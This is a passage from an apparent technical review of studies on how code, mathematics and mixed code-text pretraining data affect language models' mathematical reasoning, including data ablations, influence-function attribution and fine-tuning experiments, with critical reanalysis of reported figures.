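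These figures are average scores for the 470-million-parameter models under four training recipes. All four recipes reached 400 billion tokens before a final "cooldown" on 40 billion tokens of better data, during which the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell towards zero. The total number of training tokens is therefore the same for each recipe, unlike in Ma and colleagues' comparison, and only the split between text and code differs.

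| Recipe | Text (billions) | Code (billions) | Reasoning before cooldown | Reasoning after cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 400 | 0 | 49.0 | 54.1 |
| Half text and half code throughout | 200 | 200 | 51.8 | 53.2 |
| Half and half, then mostly text | 280 | 120 | 53.0 | 54.9 |
| Code, then mostly text | 180 | 220 | 53.3 | 52.1 |

Before cooldown, the two recipes that moved from code towards text beat text alone by 4.0 and 4.3 points, or 8.2% and 8.8% in relative terms. These recipes also had two training stages, while the text-only recipe had one. Aryabumi and colleagues did not test a recipe with two stages of text, so the change of stage may have contributed to the gains. The half-and-half recipe has a single stage, like the text-only one, so its 2.8-point advantage is a cleaner estimate of the effect of code.

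Most of the advantage disappeared in the cooldown. The text-only model rose to 54.1, less than a point below the best recipe, and the model that started with pure code fell to last place. Every recipe in the table had the same cooldown, 20% of it code, so the "text-only" model had also seen 8 billion tokens of code by the end. Late code may have given it the same benefit as early code. In a separate comparison, Aryabumi and colleagues tested cooldowns with and without code on the half-and-half model that had continued training on text. Reasoning improved by 3.6% in relative terms with code and not at all without it.

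None of these results measures mathematics. The reasoning average covers 11 benchmarks that test reading comprehension, everyday physical and social knowledge, school science, and the ability to tell whether one sentence follows from another, which ending suits a story, and which noun a pronoun refers to. These skills may help with word problems, but none of the benchmarks requires a calculation or a proof.

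The labels "code" and "text" are also imprecise. A fifth of the data in the code-first stage was markup, in formats such as HTML and Markdown, and more than half of the markup files were Markdown, which programmers mostly use for documentation. The code also included a few files in TeX, the system on which LaTeX is built. The text corpus kept its arXiv papers but left out Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, so the text-only model had mathematical papers but not the worked answers from the network's large mathematics site. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of pure code from that of mixed code and text.

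Aryabumi and colleagues also varied the code share from 0 to 100% in training runs of 200 billion tokens. Reasoning performance was best at 25% code, where it was 3.4% higher than with text alone in relative terms. It held at shares up to 75%, but with only code it was 18.3% lower than with text alone. Factual knowledge began to fall with the first increase in code. The best share for reasoning is lower than the 40–50% that Petty and colleagues found best for arithmetic, so a developer who sets the mixture using general reasoning tests may choose less code than is best for arithmetic.

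The paper's only mathematical result is in an appendix, which gives GSM8K scores for the smaller models after cooldown. The model that never saw code did worst, at 2.9%, and the model that had code at every stage scored 4.12%, a relative increase of 42%. On GSM8K's 1,319 problems, that is about 54 correct answers instead of 38, a difference of 1.7 standard errors. The direction agrees with the other experiments, but the difference could be chance, and the better model still got almost 96% of the problems wrong.

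### An apparent conflict over arithmetic

Razeghi, Ivison and colleagues, in *Backtracking Mathematical Reasoning of Language Models to the Pretraining Data*, found almost the reverse of Petty and colleagues' result. In Razeghi and colleagues' experiment, code improved step-by-step reasoning but lowered arithmetic performance.

They wanted to trace mathematical ability to parts of the pretraining data. They trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, for 2,000 more steps on one part of its own pretraining corpus at a time. Pythia had already seen this text, so the extra training roughly imitates giving that part more weight. If a part raised scores more than a random sample of the corpus did, they inferred that it contributes to mathematical ability.

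They tested the models on 200 random additions, 200 random multiplications, and ASDiv, a set of 2,305 elementary-school word problems. Each prompt contained eight solved examples, and the ASDiv examples included written-out reasoning.

| Further training | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 13.9 |
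| Random sample | 62.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| Code with comments | 41.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Code without comments | 43.0 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| Short mathematical questions and answers | 89.0 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K training problems (50 steps only) | 81.0 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 28.0 |

Code may have helped slightly on word problems. Code with comments scored 3.0 points above the random sample, almost three standard errors, but only 1.9 points above the original model, less than two standard errors. Code without comments scored 1.9 points above the random sample and 0.8 points above the original model.

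Razeghi and colleagues also concluded that mathematics data alone does not explain step-by-step reasoning, because training on short questions and answers cut the word-problem score to zero. Those school-level exercises give answers without the working, so a model trained only on them may stop writing out its reasoning. The GSM8K training problems are also mathematics data, but they include worked solutions. Training on them for just 50 steps doubled the word-problem score, a far larger gain than 2,000 steps on code produced. Part of this gain may come from familiarity with the type of problem, since GSM8K closely resembles ASDiv, but the result does not suggest that mathematics data is unimportant.

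The harm to arithmetic is narrower than their conclusion implies. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell by about 20 points, or about four standard errors, with either kind of code. Accuracy on three-digit addition did not fall, and rose from 4.5% to 9.5% with code that had no comments. Accuracy on multiplication barely changed. The conflict with Petty and colleagues therefore depends only on two-digit addition, the one calculation Pythia could do reasonably well beforehand.

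The difference in training probably explains much of the difference in results. Petty and colleagues trained their models on a mix of code and ordinary text throughout. Razeghi and colleagues trained a finished model, Pythia, on code alone just before the test, which can make a model lose skills that the new data doesn't train. Pythia's original corpus also contained code, so Razeghi and colleagues measured the effect of more code, while Petty and colleagues could compare some code with almost none.

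The tests also differ in how models answer. Pythia had to write out the sum, and one wrong digit made the answer wrong. The BigBench questions are multiple choice, so a rough idea of the answer's size can be enough. Training on a mixture could therefore improve a model's estimates without improving its exact calculation. Training Pythia further on an even mixture of code and ordinary text would show whether its drop in accuracy comes from the code or from the lack of ordinary text.

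## Removing mathematics or code from a large training corpus

Zhao and colleagues ran a more direct test than the experiments described so far, which varied the amount of code in a corpus or gave a finished model further training. They pretrained models from scratch on a large general corpus, then trained new models on the same corpus with either the mathematics or the code removed. Removing the mathematics lowered scores by more than 60% on competition problems and by 31–59% on school word problems. Removing the code raised the average mathematics score by only one or two points.

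### Separating pure code from mixed text

The corpus contained about 10 trillion tokens in seven domains: web pages, pure code, mixed code and text, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. The mathematics came from arXiv, educational websites and synthetic material on core concepts and types of proof. Zhao and colleagues compared the full mixture with one that lacked pure code and one that lacked mathematics. Because the budget was fixed, removing a domain with share r raised the share of each remaining domain proportionally, from w to w / (1 − r).

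Pure code came mainly from GitHub. A file qualified if its purpose was to solve a programming problem and more than 60% of it was code after comments and boilerplate were removed. Notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown documents and fragments of web markup went into the mixed domain. For example, a function that sorts a list is pure code, while a notebook that explains compound interest, states the formula and computes a balance is mixed. The mixed domain stayed in all three mixtures, so removing pure code shows what standalone programs add to a corpus that already contains programs accompanied by explanations.

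One comparison by Aryabumi and colleagues fits Zhao and colleagues' view that mixed text produced some of the gains credited to code. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on code alone and another with 15% of the code replaced by GitHub issues, notebooks and Stack Exchange threads. The second model scored 6.3% higher in language reasoning, in relative terms. But the added text was probably most of the English that this model read, so any other prose might have helped as much. Replacing 10% of the code with synthetic, formally verified Python problems raised the score more, by 9%. Neither comparison included a mathematics test.

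Zhao and colleagues did not test their explanation directly either, because none of their runs removed the mixed domain.

### Scores without mathematics data

The appendix gives results for four models. Two are dense models with 1 and 5 billion parameters, which use every parameter for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of the small sub-networks, or experts, in a layer. One model has 16 experts in each of these layers and the other has 32.

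| Model | Training data | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, dense | Full | 27.0 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| | No code | 29.6 | 25.6 | 0.6 |
| | No mathematics | 11.0 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 5 billion, dense | Full | 64.6 | 38.0 | 15.6 |
| | No code | 63.1 | 45.4 | 12.9 |
| | No mathematics | 44.3 | 11.6 | 2.7 |
| 16 experts | Full | 46.4 | 24.0 | 14.2 |
| | No code | 49.7 | 27.0 | 10.8 |
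| | No mathematics | 22.3 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| 32 experts | Full | 54.6 | 26.4 | 10.2 |
| | No code | 56.5 | 33.6 | 9.3 |
| | No mathematics | 25.2 | 7.0 | 1.2 |

Dividing each no-mathematics score by the full-data score gives the share that survived:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, dense | 41% | 13% | 50% |
| 5 billion, dense | 69% | 31% | 17% |
| 16 experts | 48% | 37% | 17% |
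| 32 experts | 46% | 27% | 12% |

The smallest model's 50% on OlympiadBench means little, since it is consistent with 14 correct answers out of 675 instead of 28. Otherwise, the models kept much more of their scores on school problems than on competition problems. On CMATH, the set of Chinese school problems, they kept 67–78%. School problems need arithmetic and careful reading, which a model can learn from many kinds of text. Competition problems also need techniques such as modular reduction, which are rare outside mathematical writing.

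These shares are too high as estimates of transfer, because removing the mathematics domain did not remove all the mathematics. The web domain came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 279 billion tokens of mathematical pages from that archive for *MegaMath*. Zhao and colleagues strictly separated pure code from mixed text, but they do not describe searching the web domain for mathematical pages. Wikipedia has thousands of articles on mathematics. The mixed domain, by definition, includes code interleaved with mathematical problems and derivations. Refilling the budget also gave the no-mathematics model more text from all these sources.

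Even a small amount of mathematics left in the corpus after filtering could matter. The models trained on about 49 million sequences (24,000 steps of 2,048 each). Zhao and colleagues do not give the sequence length, but the total would be 201 billion tokens at a common length of 4,096 and 403 billion at 8,192. Covering all 10 trillion tokens would have taken sequences of about 200,000 tokens, so the models probably trained on only 2–4% of the corpus. If 1% of the remaining text was mathematical, a no-mathematics model still trained on 2–4 billion tokens of mathematics. In *MathCoder 2*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that training on a corpus of 4.8 billion tokens of mathematical web pages raised a 1.3-billion-parameter code model from 4.3% to 11.4% on GSM8K and from 4.8% to 9.0% on MATH.

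Another set of ablations suggests that general web text is important. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *MobileLLM-R1*, trained small models on a collection of datasets, leaving out one at a time, and measured the change in −log p on samples of mathematical text. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, increased this value more than leaving out OpenWebMath. However, the remaining mathematics data could have partly compensated for the absence of OpenWebMath. The researchers had also selected the test text with the classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu, which favoured that dataset.

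*MathaMAGICal* (2026) avoids the problem of hidden mathematics by using an artificial system of arithmetic. It trained very small models on either web text or code, then on material about this system, including basic facts, descriptions of procedures, code traces and worked examples. With a random part of this material removed, the models trained first on web text solved an average of 129.5 of 200 test problems, and those trained first on code solved 160.5. Removing the worked examples instead reduced both scores to zero. Removing the code traces did no more harm than random removal, with scores of 135.0 after web text and 160.0 after code.

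The worked examples were necessary when no similar examples remained elsewhere. The result shows that the outcome can be very different when a deletion is complete, but it covers only one artificial skill and one question format, so it does not show that a large model without any mathematics data would score zero on GSM8K. Training on code first still helped. After the same 800 steps on the arithmetic material, the model that had started with code solved 130 problems, and the one that had started with web text solved 26. The gap was much smaller in the deletion runs, which continued for 600 steps from just before each model acquired the skill, so the code probably made the skill faster to learn.

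Even if no hidden mathematics remains in the corpus, the share of its score that a model keeps after mathematics data is removed does not measure how much other data contributed to the full score. If mathematics and other data teach the same arithmetic, a model can lose either one and keep much of the skill. A model could keep 69% of its GSM8K score without mathematics data even if that data alone could produce most of the original score.

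### Whether code harms mathematics

Zhao and colleagues conclude that code can hurt mathematical performance as well as fail to improve it. In a summary for general readers, they write that under a fixed budget, code "can even compete with math and knowledge-heavy tasks". For their main model, including code lowered the average mathematics score by 14.38% in relative terms. The losses were largest on hard tests, at 71.53% on Minerva-Math (a set of university-level problems), 47.16% on OlympiadBench and 22.64% on MATH. On GSM8K, the model with code did 0.4% better.

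The appendix table omits the main model, which apparently has 64 experts, so that model's losses in points are unknown and could be small where its scores were low. The table does allow a check on the other four models. Here a positive number is how many points higher the model with code scored, and the last column is the average of the seven or eight mathematics tests listed for each model.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva-Math | Average |
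|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, dense | −2.6 | −2.8 | +3.6 | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 5 billion, dense | +1.5 | −7.4 | +2.7 | +3.7 | −1.4 |
| 16 experts | −3.3 | −3.0 | +3.4 | −3.3 | −0.9 |
| 32 experts | −1.9 | −7.2 | +0.9 | −3.7 | −2.1 |

These results only partly agree with the main findings, though Zhao and colleagues describe them as consistent. With code in the training corpus, all four models scored lower on MATH500, in line with the headline figures, but higher on OlympiadBench, the opposite of the main model's result. On Minerva-Math, the mixture-of-experts models scored lower with code and the dense models scored higher.

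Averaged over the four models, code lowered MATH500 scores by 5.1 points and raised OlympiadBench scores by 2.6 points. Assuming independent runs, each average is more than three standard errors from zero, so chance in the choice of problems does not easily explain the disagreement. The results also don't fit a rule that code does more harm as problems get harder, because OlympiadBench is the harder test. The no-code model scored higher in 19 of the 30 comparisons in the mathematics table.

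Such small differences support only limited conclusions. Zhao and colleagues report one score for each setting, with no repeated runs, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The appendix also contains errors. The table sorts its benchmarks into five groups and gives an "Overall" score for each, but in four groups these scores are identical for the 16-expert and 32-expert models. The 32-expert scores were probably copied from the 16-expert ones. In general knowledge, for example, the printed score for the full-data model is 52.29, which matches the average of the two tests with 16 experts, but the average with 32 experts is 52.70. The "Overall" scores for mathematics do differ between the two models, but they don't match the averages of the listed tests, perhaps because they include other tests. The scores on individual benchmarks are more reliable but may also contain errors.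 One entry gives the 32-expert model 20.23% on PIQA, a two-choice test on which guessing would score 50%.

Extra mathematics could also explain the small average gain without code, because refilling the budget gave the no-code model more of it. Zhao and colleagues put the usual share of code in general-purpose training at 10–30%, though they don't give the share in their own corpus. Within that range, the no-code model would have trained on 11–43% more mathematics than the full-data model. Removing mathematics lowered scores by 13–16 points on the same tests, so this much extra could plausibly account for the one or two points gained. Replacing the code with web text while holding mathematics constant would show whether code itself does any harm.

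Zhou and colleagues observed this kind of substitution more directly. They continued training a 1-billion-parameter model for 5 billion tokens, replacing different shares of the mathematical text with code, and tested it on a set of mathematics benchmarks. Replacing 12.5% or 20% of the text did not lower the average score for written-out reasoning, which was 19.0 without code and 19.3 and 19.5 with these shares. The score fell to 16.4 when code made up a third of the data and 17.5 when it made up half. The average score for solving problems by writing programs rose from 15.6 without code to 18.4 with 20% code.

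Other ablations have found benefits from code. In the *MobileLLM-R1* runs, leaving out StarCoder, a large code dataset, made the models worse at predicting both mathematical text and programs. StarCoder includes notebooks, so the benefit may come from text mixed with code rather than from code alone. At a much larger scale, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes two models that each used 23 billion parameters per token. The model trained on about 50% code ended with a lower loss on scientific and mathematical text than the model trained on extra scientific and mathematical data, although smaller models had shown the reverse. The researchers suspect that some of the extra science data was too repetitive to help a large model. The result is therefore weak evidence that code itself helped, but it counts against a general rule that code competes with mathematics.

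Zhao and colleagues also recorded which experts their main model used, to look for signs of competition. Removing code from training changed part of the routing on mathematics problems as well as on programming tasks. Code therefore affected how the model processed mathematics, but the change in routing does not show whether the effect was a gain or a loss.

### Structured mathematics text

If pure code does not improve reasoning, a property it shares with other text might. Zhao and colleagues looked for mathematical texts visibly organised like a program, for example with numbered steps, subgoals, separate cases and a final check. They call these texts cognitive scaffolds.

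To find these documents, they trained a simple text classifier on 200,000 samples of code and 200,000 samples of ordinary web text, from which they had removed anything that looked like code. They then ran the classifier on their mathematics data and kept the documents it scored as code-like. These replaced part of the other mathematics, so the amount of mathematics in the corpus stayed the same. The olympiad solution about n² + n + 1 is an example, and its original form has headings such as "Step 2: Key modular reduction" with the algebra indented below them.

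The average mathematics score rose by 17.56% in relative terms. OlympiadBench rose by 47.78%, College Math (a set of university problems) by 30.05% and MATH by 23.17%. GSM8K fell by 6.29% and CMATH by 2.00%, while programming scores fell by about 1%. As with the code ablation, these relative changes come without scores for the main model, so their size in points is unknown.

The gain on hard problems is evidence that the kind of mathematics data matters, since the quantity did not change. It is weaker evidence that structure was responsible. The classifier identified code with a precision of 0.9998, but this measures how well it separates code from web text, not how well it recognises good reasoning. It may have learned mostly layout. Zhao and colleagues' measure of indentation rose from 0.0006 in the original mathematics data to 0.54 in the selected texts. The selected texts were also more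 than five times as long but contained only 31% more derivation steps on average (4.4 compared with 3.4). By this count, they had about a quarter as many steps for their length.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the fall in GSM8K scores to structured reasoning interfering with problems that a model can solve directly in ordinary language. But the cause may instead be subject matter. If the classifier happened to pick more olympiad solutions and fewer pages of school arithmetic, scores would rise on hard benchmarks and fall on GSM8K regardless of layout. They could separate the two explanations by training on the same solutions rewritten as plain paragraphs.

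A smaller experiment suggests that worked solutions need not harm performance on easy problems. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and worked solutions. Replacing 10–20% of the web pages with solutions lowered the loss on GSM8K, and the loss was lowest at 20%. Language models had generated these solutions from existing benchmarks, so they probably resembled GSM8K more closely than Zhao and colleagues' selected texts did. The experiment also measured loss rather than the share of correct answers.

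### Code paired with mathematical steps

Lu and colleagues tested the value of mixed text more directly, by comparing mathematical steps, code, and the two together. They had a language model pick out each substantial calculation in passages from a mathematics corpus. For each one, the model listed the conditions, the formula and the result, then wrote a short Python program to do the calculation. For compound interest, the conditions would be the deposit, the rate and the number of years, and the program would compute the final balance. Lu and colleagues ran every program and discarded those that failed or gave a different result from the one listed. This left 2.7 billion tokens of steps paired with code.

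They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter code model on 16.5 billion tokens of basic mathematics data plus one of four additions. One addition, used as a control, was text that the same language model had rewritten to improve its quality, without being asked to write any code.

| Added to the basic data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| Code only | 22.1 | 14.6 |
| Rewritten text | 21.3 | 15.7 |
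| Steps paired with code | 25.5 | 17.8 |

The paired version scored highest on both MATH and GSM8K. On MATH, it beat code alone by 3.2 points (more than four standard errors) but steps alone by only 1.1 points (1.5 standard errors), so most of its advantage over code alone came from the written steps. On GSM8K, it beat steps alone by 2.8 points (1.7 standard errors). It also beat steps alone by 18.8 points on questions from the SAT, an American university admissions test, but that gain corresponds to only six more correct answers out of 32.

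The paired data also contained more text than either part alone, so some of its advantage may come from extra training. Adding the pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 4.1 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on MATH, but the comparison run used only the basic data, with no other text in place of the pairs. Existing code helped much less in a separate test on the small model. After training on a corpus of mathematical web pages, the model scored 11.4% on GSM8K and 9.0% on MATH. Adding 1.7 billion tokens of programs that use mathematical software packages raised these scores to 12.1% and 9.4%, and both gains were within sampling error.

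Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment without the difference in quantity, using 5 billion training tokens in every run. Each mixture in the table was seven parts mathematical text to one part of the material shown.

| One-eighth of the training data | Written reasoning | Solving by program |
|---|---|---|
| Existing code | 18.8 | 19.5 |
| Code translated into Python by a language model | 19.0 | 20.6 |
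| Mathematical text interleaved with code | 22.5 | 28.1 |

Adding existing code did not improve written reasoning, since text alone had scored 19.0. The interleaved material raised that score by 3.5 points and improved problem solving with programs far more. Language models wrote both the interleaved material and the translated code, so machine writing alone does not explain the gain. But the interleaved material was built from mathematical documents, while the translated code came from general programs that a filter had selected as relevant to mathematics. Training on an equal amount of the same mathematical content in prose, without code, would show how much the programs contributed.

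## Tracing solutions back to training documents

Removing a whole domain from the training data directly tests what that domain contributes, but it cannot show which of its documents mattered. Retraining the model once for each missing document would take too much computation to be practical. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, instead use a single trained model to estimate how its answers would change if one training document had more weight.

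### How influence functions work

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise J(θ), the average loss over all N training documents. If one document x has extra weight ε, training minimises

J(θ) + ε L(x, θ),

where L(x, θ) is the loss on that document, the sum of its −log p penalties. Setting ε to 1/N has the same effect as including the document twice, and setting it to −1/N has the same effect as deleting it. The best parameters depend on ε, and the aim is to find how fast they change as ε moves away from zero.

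At a minimum the slope is zero, so ∇J(θ) + ε∇L(x, θ) = 0. Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(x, θ) = 0, or dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Let f(θ) be the log-probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. By the chain rule, the influence of document x on that answer is

df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient of the document's loss, a list of how much that loss would rise with a small increase in each parameter. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, which accounts for the minus sign.
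- H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of J. It measures how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated change small in directions where the loss on the whole corpus would rise quickly.
- ∇f(θ) lists how the answer's log-probability would change with each parameter. The raised T means that this list is multiplied entry by entry with the estimated parameter changes and the products are added up.

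In a model with one parameter, where ∇L is −0.4, H is 2 and ∇f is 0.5, extra weight on the document raises the parameter at a rate of 0.4/2 = 0.2. The log-probability of the answer then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the document's influence is positive. If ∇f were −0.5, the document would make the answer less probable.

H is too large to compute for a real model, since a model with 7 billion parameters gives it 7 billion squared entries, or about 5 × 10¹⁹. Researchers at Anthropic therefore adapted an approximation called EK-FAC to large language models. It treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H from much smaller matrices. It also leaves out the attention layers, which carry information from one token to another, and treats them as fixed. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, but developers stop training large models before that point,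 so the method needs a further approximation.

### Tracing simple mathematics in two models

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Ranking a whole corpus for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they sampled 5 million documents from all stages of training, each 512 tokens long, for a total of about 2.5 billion tokens.

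Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions for the 7-billion-parameter model were 20 two-step calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 that asked for the slope of a line through two points. The larger model had the same slope questions and 20 linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91. Ruis and colleagues chose types of problem the model solved at least 80% of the time. They scored each document by its influence on the whole answer, including the working, and divided the score by the answer's negative log-probability so that long and short answers were comparable.

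If a model learns a general method for finding slopes, the documents that help with one slope question should also help with another. To test this, Ruis and colleagues correlated the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. In the smaller model, the average correlation between slope questions was 0.32. They also included control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. One of these ("The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?") had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the slope questions.

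They then counted how many of the 190 possible pairs within each type had a higher correlation than any question of that type had with an unrelated question.

| Model | Type of question | Pairs above the highest unrelated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Two-step arithmetic | 84 of 190 |
| 7 billion | Slopes | 120 of 190 |
| 35 billion | Slopes | 138 of 190 |
| 35 billion | Linear equations | 34 of 190 |

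The evidence for a shared method is therefore good for slopes, moderate for arithmetic and weak for equations. Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation between equations to superficial similarity. Layout also affects the correlations for the other types. Two slope answers from the larger model that differed only in their numbers correlated at 0.89, while two from the smaller model that used the same method but different line breaks correlated at 0.55.

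The scores did not generally correlate between different types of problem. A document that helped with slopes was no more likely than others to help with arithmetic or equations. The result supports the view that models learn a procedure and apply it to new numbers, which is a narrower ability than general reasoning.

### Where the answers appear

A model could also answer by recalling solutions it had seen. Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer to each question in the 500 documents most influential for that question, the top 0.01% of the sample. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, even though they counted an answer as found when its steps appeared in separate documents.

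This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the sample contained few complete solutions. In a wider search, Ruis and colleagues found individual steps outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but found every step for only one question. Counting documents gives a fairer comparison. With the smaller model, 35 of the 73 documents they found with a factual answer were in the top 0.02% for that question, compared with 9 of the 43 that contained a reasoning step. Whether a document contains the answer seems to matter less for reasoning than for factual questions, though it may still matter.

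The models might also rely on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for arithmetic with small numbers, and they point out that the influential documents they found were clearly relevant. A page of solved exercises on the order of operations was among the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions. Documents that show how to calculate a slope were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. The researchers identified by hand 13 different documents that gave the method as mathematics and 7 that gave it as code, including a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1).

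### Code among the most influential documents

Ruis and colleagues also compared how often each source appeared among the influential documents with how often it would appear in a random selection of the training data. For reasoning questions, Stack Exchange appeared about ten times as often as expected near the top of the rankings, and its highest figures were 50 times for the smaller model and 62 times for the larger one. Other code sources appeared about twice as often as expected, from the top 50 documents down to the top 50,000. For factual questions, they appeared about half as often as expected in the lower part of that range.

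Much of this evidence concerns mixed text rather than pure code. Stack Exchange pages mix code with explanation, and some are about mathematics, not programming. A dataset of mathematics and trivia also had high multiples for reasoning questions, 24 for the smaller model and 21 for the larger one.

The influential code was also mostly mathematical. Ruis and colleagues had a larger Cohere model label how each question's top 500 documents related to it, allowing more than one label per document. For the arithmetic questions, the model applied the label "code that contains arithmetic" 4,038 times and the label for code without any mathematics 277 times. The first label is broad, since most programs contain some arithmetic. Even so, a program that computes a slope expresses mathematics in another notation, so its influence is not evidence that a sorting routine or a web server would help with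 mathematical reasoning.

The same sources were about as common among the most harmful documents, which would make the model's answer less probable if given extra weight. Code therefore had large effects in both directions, and the rankings do not show which was larger overall. Ruis and colleagues do not explain what distinguishes helpful code from harmful code. Code and Stack Exchange were also unusually common in the rankings for the control questions, so their prominence must be partly due to something other than reasoning, such as the layout of the answers or the presence of numbers.

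### From probability to accuracy

An influence score estimates a change in the probability of one written answer, and that change may not affect how many problems the model solves. To test whether influence scores relate to accuracy, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that includes some counting and subtraction. They then removed the 2,000 examples with the highest influence and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. Average accuracy over five such runs was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 examples at random. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy was 74% after removing the 2,500 most influential of 10,000 examples and 81% after removing 2,500 at random.

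The scores identified examples that affected accuracy, at least in fine-tuning. A simpler method, comparing gradients without H, did almost as well on DROP, at 43%, but its 79% on RACE was not reliably different from random removal. DROP and RACE were both reading tests with only 50 questions each, and the model trained on the examples just before the test. The study did not retrain a model without the influential pretraining documents, so the effect of the slope documents on accuracy in mathematics remains an estimate.

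For the 20 slope questions that both models answered, the average correlation between the two models' document scores was only 0.03. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the larger model relies on very different data from the smaller one. Estimation error could also explain some of the disagreement, since the scores depend on many approximations. A list of helpful documents from one model may therefore be a poor guide to the data another model needs.

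### A map of influence in Olmo 3

Influence scores for single documents are noisy, but averaging over many similar documents reduces the noise. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, did this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They sorted web pages and PDFs into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 bins such as "software development, tutorial". They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.7 million in all, and averaged the scores within each bin. They computed the scores with TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients of the documents and the test questions, with an approximate correction for curvature.

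Neither of the two tests of science and mathematics measures mathematics alone. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and the STEM part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, covers mathematics among other subjects. Technical documentation, a format that includes software manuals and source code, had the highest average influence of any format on both tests, at 1.97 standard deviations above the mean of all bins for ARC-Challenge and 2.29 for MMLU STEM. Its influence was even higher on the social-science part of MMLU, at 2.40, so these results may not show that code is especially useful for science and mathematics.

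The topics give slightly clearer evidence. Pages about software development had 0.63 standard deviations more influence on MMLU STEM than on MMLU's social-science questions. Some of this difference may come from subject knowledge, because MMLU STEM includes computer science. The map also omits the sources most relevant to the dispute over code and mathematics. Matlin and colleagues did not sort Olmo 3's dedicated code, mathematical web pages, arXiv papers or Wikipedia into bins, because the categories were designed for ordinary web pages.

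They tested the map by unlearning, which means training a model further to make it worse at predicting chosen documents while preserving its other abilities. For each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random documents from the same topic. If the scores are right, unlearning the influential documents should do more damage.

It did so clearly for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. The evidence was weak for MMLU STEM, where one statistical test found a difference and another did not. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents typically did slightly more damage. The experiments therefore support the map's account of social reasoning but provide little support for its account of science and mathematics. Unlearning is also only a rough substitute for removing documents from the training data, since a model that has unlearned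 a document is not the same as one that never trained on it.

In a further check, the influence scores did not predict the damage from unlearning. Unlearning pages about social life caused the largest loss of any topic on tests of understanding other people's beliefs and intentions, though those pages had only middling influence scores. Across all topics, the rank correlation between influence and damage was about zero.

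### Influence in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, so researchers can calculate the influence of every example and then retrain the model to test their conclusions. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) calculated how much each training example raised the average log-probability of 100 correct answers.

They began with Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on 100,000 mathematics examples and 75,000 programming examples with short answers. The examples with the most influence on GSM8K were mostly mathematics, but many programming examples also had fairly high influence. Harder problems from MATH had more influence than easier ones on GSM8K and on a set of short Python tasks.

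They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 mathematics and programming problems with long solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Hard mathematics again had high influence in both domains. Hard programming problems had more influence than easy ones on mathematics but less on programming. The paper concludes that hard mathematics and easy code improve reasoning across domains, but its results for code do not fully support this.

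Kou and colleagues used these scores to design a new training set of the same size, replacing easy mathematics problems with harder ones and hard programming problems with easier ones. They also tried the reverse. LiveCodeBench in the table is a programming test with 400 problems.

| Model | Training set | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Original | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
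| | Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| | Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14 billion | Original | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| | Harder mathematics, easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
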